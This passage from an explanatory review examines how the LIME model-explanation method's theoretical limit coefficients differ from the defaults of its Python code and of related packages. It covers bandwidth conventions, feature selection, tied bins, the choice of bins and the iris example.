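Feature selection also adds noise, because a feature near the cutoff may enter the regression in one run and drop out in the next. Its reported coefficient then jumps between zero and some other value, so the average over many runs may not equal the limit coefficient, even for tabular data. The simulations that closely match the theory leave out feature selection, so they do not test any of this.

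### Evidence from other researchers

Most of the direct comparisons between formulas and runs appear in the papers that derived the formulas. Tan and colleagues provide a partial outside check on convergence. They compared LIME with GLIME-Binomial, which has the same limit but draws different samples. On both ResNet18 and a small vision transformer, the two methods' explanations grew more alike as the number of samples rose. The difference quickly approached zero at $\sigma=5$, but at small $\sigma$ it shrank so slowly that waiting for full agreement was impractical. This supports the existence of a common limit for real networks, though it does not test the formulas for particular models.

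Comparing explanations with a known data-generating process tests whether they recover the relationships in the data, rather than how close a run comes to its theoretical value. Wang and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, often looked accurate on average but sometimes badly misrepresented the simulated relationships, even when the trained model predicted well. Correlation between features was the main data-related factor in these errors. Equally accurate models could also rely on different features and receive different explanations. An explanation can misrepresent the data even if every run of LIME matches its theoretical limit exactly, because that limit describes the trained model.

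## Which results depend on the default settings of the LIME code?

Most of the formulas for limit coefficients match the code people run, or need only a small correction. The exceptions are the formulas for columns with many tied values and for documents with more than ten distinct words, from which LIME drops some words before the final fit. The user's choice of bins and training set can change an explanation much more than these discrepancies do.

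The reference code is Ribeiro's Python package, lime. Python's package index, PyPI (2016), dates the package's latest release, 0.2.0.1, to 26 June 2020, and the piwheels listing *LIME* still listed no newer version in June 2026. uithub, which prints code repositories as plain text, has the text, image and regression files as of commit fd7eb2e. Hugging Face's *lime tabular* is a slightly older copy of the tabular file and lacks the choice of sampling method that the official documentation, *lime package*, describes.

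### The bandwidth and the first sample

The tabular code sets the bandwidth to $0.75\sqrt d$. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* writes $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper has $0.75d$. Under the default weights with four bins, these formulas give the following matching probabilities:

| Bandwidth | $q$, two columns | $q$, ten columns |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75\sqrt d$ (code) | 0.34 | 0.27 |
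| $\sqrt{0.75d}$ | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| $0.75d$ | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The choice of formula makes no difference for additive models, and little for others unless a coefficient is already close to changing sign.

The text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to 0.25 in the papers. A user who copies 0.25 from the papers into the text code gets an effective bandwidth of 0.0025. In a document with 35 distinct words, a sample that lacks one word then has a weight of about $6\times10^{-8}$, and the ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient to nearly zero. The image code does not multiply the distance, so setting its bandwidth to 0.25 gives an effective bandwidth of 0.25.

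LIME's image code uses the cosine distance by default, as Garreau and Mardaoui wrote, whereas Tan and colleagues used the Euclidean distance.

All three versions put the unperturbed input $\xi$ first among the $n$ samples, whereas the analyses treat every sample as a random draw. This one sample doesn't affect the limit, but it can matter in a real run because it has every feature present, which puts it at the edge of the data. Let $r$ be the model's output for $\xi$ minus the prediction of a surrogate fitted without that sample. Including $\xi$ raises every coefficient by about $0.0035\,r$ for an image with 65 superpixels and 1,000 samples, and by about $0.0014\,r$ for a table with ten columns and 5,000 samples.

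These amounts are well below the usual sampling noise, but they can exceed the coefficients of a model that needs many features at once. For the detector that needs ten superpixels, each of the ten has a limit coefficient of 0.002. The first sample adds about 0.0035 to the coefficients of all 65 superpixels, including the 55 that the detector doesn't use. In the 38% of runs where no random sample keeps all ten, the code therefore returns small positive coefficients for all 65 instead of zeros, and these coefficients don't show where the shape is.

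### Which features reach the final fit

By default, the code reports at most ten features for tables and text, and up to 100,000 for images. If the limit is six or lower, it adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit. Otherwise, it fits all features with a ridge penalty of 0.01, keeps those with the largest coefficients and refits them with a penalty of 1.

Tables with up to ten columns and images therefore keep all their features, as the theorems assume. Most documents lose some words, which can inflate the coefficients of the words that remain, as in the earlier 30-word example. To get the coefficients that Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas predict, a user has to turn feature selection off or set the limit to at least the number of distinct words in the document.

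The text code is also case-sensitive, so "Good" and "good" are separate features. Many text models convert everything to lower case first. Suppose such a model returns 1 if "good" is present, and the review contains both forms. Either form is enough for the model to return 1, so $f(x)=z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. In a long review, each form then gets a coefficient of about 0.37 at the default bandwidth, compared with 1 if the review contained only one form.

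For images, the code draws a new random seed for the segmentation in each run unless the user supplies one. If this changes the superpixels, two runs use different features, and their explanations may converge to different limits.

### Ties, categories and values outside the training range

The tabular theorem assumes that LIME picks each of the $p$ bins with probability $1/p$. The code instead picks each bin with probability equal to its share of the training data. The two rules agree when no values are tied, because quantile bins then hold equal shares, but ties can make the shares unequal even in well-behaved data. In the iris data set of 150 flowers, which the package's tests use, the quartiles of sepal width are 2.8, 3.0 and 3.3 cm. Many flowers have exactly these widths, so the four bins hold 31%, 24%, 20% and 25% of the flowers.

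The theorem needs only a small change to cover this. Let $\rho_b$ be the share of training rows in bin $b$, and $\rho_*$ the share in the bin of $\xi$. The columns are still independent and the weight still has one factor per column, so the coefficient is still a difference of two means. The matching probability now varies by column,

$$q_j=\frac{\rho_*}{\rho_*+(1-\rho_*)\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}},$$

and the mean outside the bin of $\xi$ weights the other bins by their frequencies. For a linear model, this gives

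$$\beta_j=a_j\left(\mu_{jb^*}-\sum_{b\ne b^*}\frac{\rho_b}{1-\rho_*}\,\mu_{jb}\right).$$

For sepal width in the four-column iris table, $q_j$ ranges from 0.24 to 0.36, while the original formula gives 0.29 for every bin.

The effect is larger when more values are tied. Suppose 60% of a lender's applicants have no savings, 15% have up to 4 thousand, with an average of 2 thousand, and 25% have more, with an average of 20 thousand. Since the first two quartiles are both zero, the code merges them, leaving three bins. If a linear model adds one point per thousand saved, an applicant in the middle bin gets a savings coefficient of $2-5/0.85\approx-3.9$. If the bins were equally likely, the coefficient would be $2-10=-8$.

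The code at this commit also makes an error when at least a quarter of the training rows share a column's minimum, so that the lowest bin contains only that value. For this bin, the code should return the minimum but returns its standardised value, which is 0. This is harmless for savings, where the minimum is 0. But many people live alone, so for household size LIME sends the model rows with a value of 0 instead of 1.

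*Looking Deeper* covers only continuous columns, but the corrected formula applies to categorical ones too, because the code also draws categories by their training frequency. The formula is accurate with enough samples, but the coefficient from a single run may be noisy if the applicant's category is rare. If a category makes up 1% of the training rows, only about 50 of 5,000 samples keep it, and the standard error of its coefficient can reach about 0.07, roughly four times the value for a quartile bin.

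If the applicant's category never occurs in the training data, only the first sample has a 1 in that column. $\Sigma$ is then not invertible, so the limit coefficient does not exist. LIME still returns a number. Because of the ridge penalty, this number is about half the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the surrogate's prediction from the other columns. A user could easily mistake it for the effect of the category, although it reflects any error that the rest of the surrogate makes at $\xi$.

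Numbers outside the training range cause less trouble. The code assigns them to the nearest outer bin, so the formula for the limit still holds, although the theorem formally excludes this case. If the oldest person in the training data is 70, an applicant aged 95 gets the same limit coefficients as an otherwise identical applicant aged 69. Apart from the applicant's own row, no sample has an age above 70, so the explanation describes the model's behavior at ages below the applicant's.

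### Choosing the bins

For each column, the package makes its *entropy* bins by fitting a decision tree with at most eight leaves to the training labels and using the tree's splits as bin edges.

The iris data show how much the choice between quartile, decile and entropy bins, or no bins at all, matters. Consider a model that returns 1 if a petal is at most 2.45 cm long and 0 otherwise, which separates the species *setosa* from the other two. A flower with a petal of 1.7 cm gets the output 1. The edges in the package's tests and the petal lengths in the data set give the following coefficients for petal length:

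| Bins | Bin of the flower | Mean output inside | Mean output outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 1.60 to 4.35 | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| Decile | 1.50 to 1.70 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Entropy | up to 2.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | | | | −0.43 per standard deviation |

With the default quartiles, LIME gives petal length a negative coefficient, counting it as evidence against *setosa*, although petal length is the only reason the model returned 1. This happens because the flower shares its bin mostly with longer-petalled flowers of another species. The entropy bins give the ideal answer here because the model's threshold is also the best split of the labels. They would work less well for a model that has learned something different from the labels. Without bins, the coefficient is also negative, but this is correct because the coefficient is a slope and longer petals lower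 the output.

With binning off, the code samples around the training mean by default. Setting `sample_around_instance` makes it sample around the instance being explained, which brings LIME close to C-LIME. With binning on, the code ignores this setting without a warning. The code also silently skips binning when the training data are in a sparse matrix, a format that stores only nonzero values, so Theorem 1 does not apply to such data even under the default settings.

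The training set passed to LIME also affects the result, because it determines the bin edges. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 1 and the input is 4. If the training column is uniform on $[-10,10]$, the input's quartile bin runs from 0 to 5 and the coefficient is 3.33. If the column is instead uniform on $[0,20]$, the same input falls in the lowest bin and the coefficient is $2.5-12.5=-10$.

Even two random samples from the same population can give different explanations for the same input. With 100 rows from the column on $[-10,10]$, the upper quartile has a standard error of about 0.87 around its true value of 5. An input of 4.9 therefore falls in the top bin about 45% of the time and gets a coefficient near 10. Otherwise, its coefficient is usually near 3.3. With 10,000 rows, it still falls in the top bin about 12% of the time. Drawing more perturbed samples does not reduce this variation,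 because LIME fixes the bin edges before it starts sampling. Users can keep explanations comparable by reusing one set of edges, which the package lets them supply along with other training statistics.

### Counting mismatches or measuring distance

The two tabular papers reach different conclusions about linear models largely because the first measures the distance between actual values, while *Looking Deeper*, like the default code, counts mismatched bins.

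| | Counting mismatches | Distance between values |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth's effect on a linear model | none | changes size and sign |
| When a used column gets zero | the bin's mean equals the average over all bins | at a critical bandwidth |
| Two inputs in the same cell | same limit coefficients | usually different ones |
| Model behavior far outside the bin | counts as much as behavior just outside | counts for less |
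| Column the model ignores | zero | zero |

No combination of the package's options reproduces the first paper's variant. The user can choose another distance, but with binning on, the code applies it to the vectors of zeros and ones. With binning off, the code measures the distance between actual values but also fits the regression to those values. Users of the package will therefore not encounter the critical bandwidth for linear models, which is a property of the simplified variant.

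If LIME used the cosine distance on a binned table, the weight would no longer be a product of one factor per column. It would still depend only on the number of mismatches, so if the bins were equally full, the shared formula for text and images would apply, with a keeping probability of $1/p$ instead of one half. A column that the model ignores could then get a small nonzero coefficient.

### Other packages

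Some packages change only a default value. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular* wraps the reference code but sets the tabular bandwidth to 25, the value the text version uses. Theorem 1 still applies, with $q = 0.25$ for four equally full bins.

R Project's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) describes the lime package for R as a port of the Python one. The R package differs more for tables. It uses the Gower distance, which divides the difference in each numerical column by the column's range and averages the results. The weight then varies within a bin and does not split into one factor per column, so Theorem 1 is no longer exact. With many columns, the average difference varies little between samples, so the weights are nearly equal and the formula for a very wide bandwidth should be a good approximation.

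The R package also treats ties differently. When quantile bins are not feasible, it falls back on standard bins, according to the changelog in *lime 0.5.4*, while the Python code merges the edges. The same column can therefore have different bins in the two languages. The R package has matched the Python version's penalty only since version 0.5.0, according to *lime 0.5.3*, so the results on ridge shrinkage do not apply to earlier R versions.

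Two other R packages, iml and localModel, depart further from the theory. Both add a lasso penalty, which can set coefficients to exactly zero. iml uses rows of real data instead of artificial samples. Its columns therefore stay correlated, so a column that a nonlinear model ignores can get a nonzero coefficient, and the formulas for binned columns do not apply. localModel cuts each column where the model's output changes, which would avoid the wrong sign in the iris example. Its features are still zeros and ones, but Theorem 1's probabilities for quantile bins do not apply to them.

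Captum, a library for PyTorch networks, flips a fair coin for each feature, as LIME does for images, but also fits a lasso by default. Unlike LIME's ridge penalty, this one does not fade as $n$ grows, because the lasso averages the squared errors instead of adding them up. With equal weights and the default penalty of 0.01, minimising

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14(b-\beta_j)^2+0.01\,|b|$$

moves each limit coefficient 0.04 towards zero, and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. A detector that needs two superpixels gives each 0.46 instead of 0.5, and one that needs ten gives them all zero. Captum's default weights also depend on the pixel values, which makes these numbers approximate. The on-minus-off formula therefore carries over only after this correction, and the sum rule for models fails because the lasso is not linear in the outputs.

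Xplique also switches each feature off with probability one half. Its documentation page, *LIME*, gives defaults of 150 samples, the Euclidean distance and a bandwidth of 45. If the distance is between vectors of zeros and ones, this wide bandwidth makes the weights almost equal, so the on-minus-off formula holds. Xplique can also measure similarity between the inputs themselves. Switching off a superpixel that differs strongly from its replacement then lowers a sample's weight more than switching off others does, which removes the symmetry that the image formula relies on.

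According to FOR-sight-ai's documentation, Interpreto, a library for language models, changes each word of a text independently with probability one half and draws 100 samples by default. The $\alpha_m$ values for images therefore apply instead of Mardaoui and Garreau's values for text. If a model needs three particular words to be present, each gets a coefficient of about 0.25 with a wide bandwidth, compared with 0.3 in LIME's text version. With only 100 samples, the standard error can reach 0.1 even for a short text, and a text of 100 distinct words has more coefficients than samples.

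ELI5 uses the cosine similarity directly as the weight for text. With that change alone, the shared formula would still hold, because the weight still depends only on how many words are missing. Combined with LIME's own deletions, this weight would give each of two needed words a coefficient of about 0.56 in a long document, compared with 0.5 for a very wide bandwidth and 0.63 for the default. But ELI5 also fits a classifier instead of a linear regression, and its default features include pairs of neighbouring words. Its coefficients therefore have no closed form of the kind that Mardaoui and Garreau derived, and the sum rule does not apply to them either.
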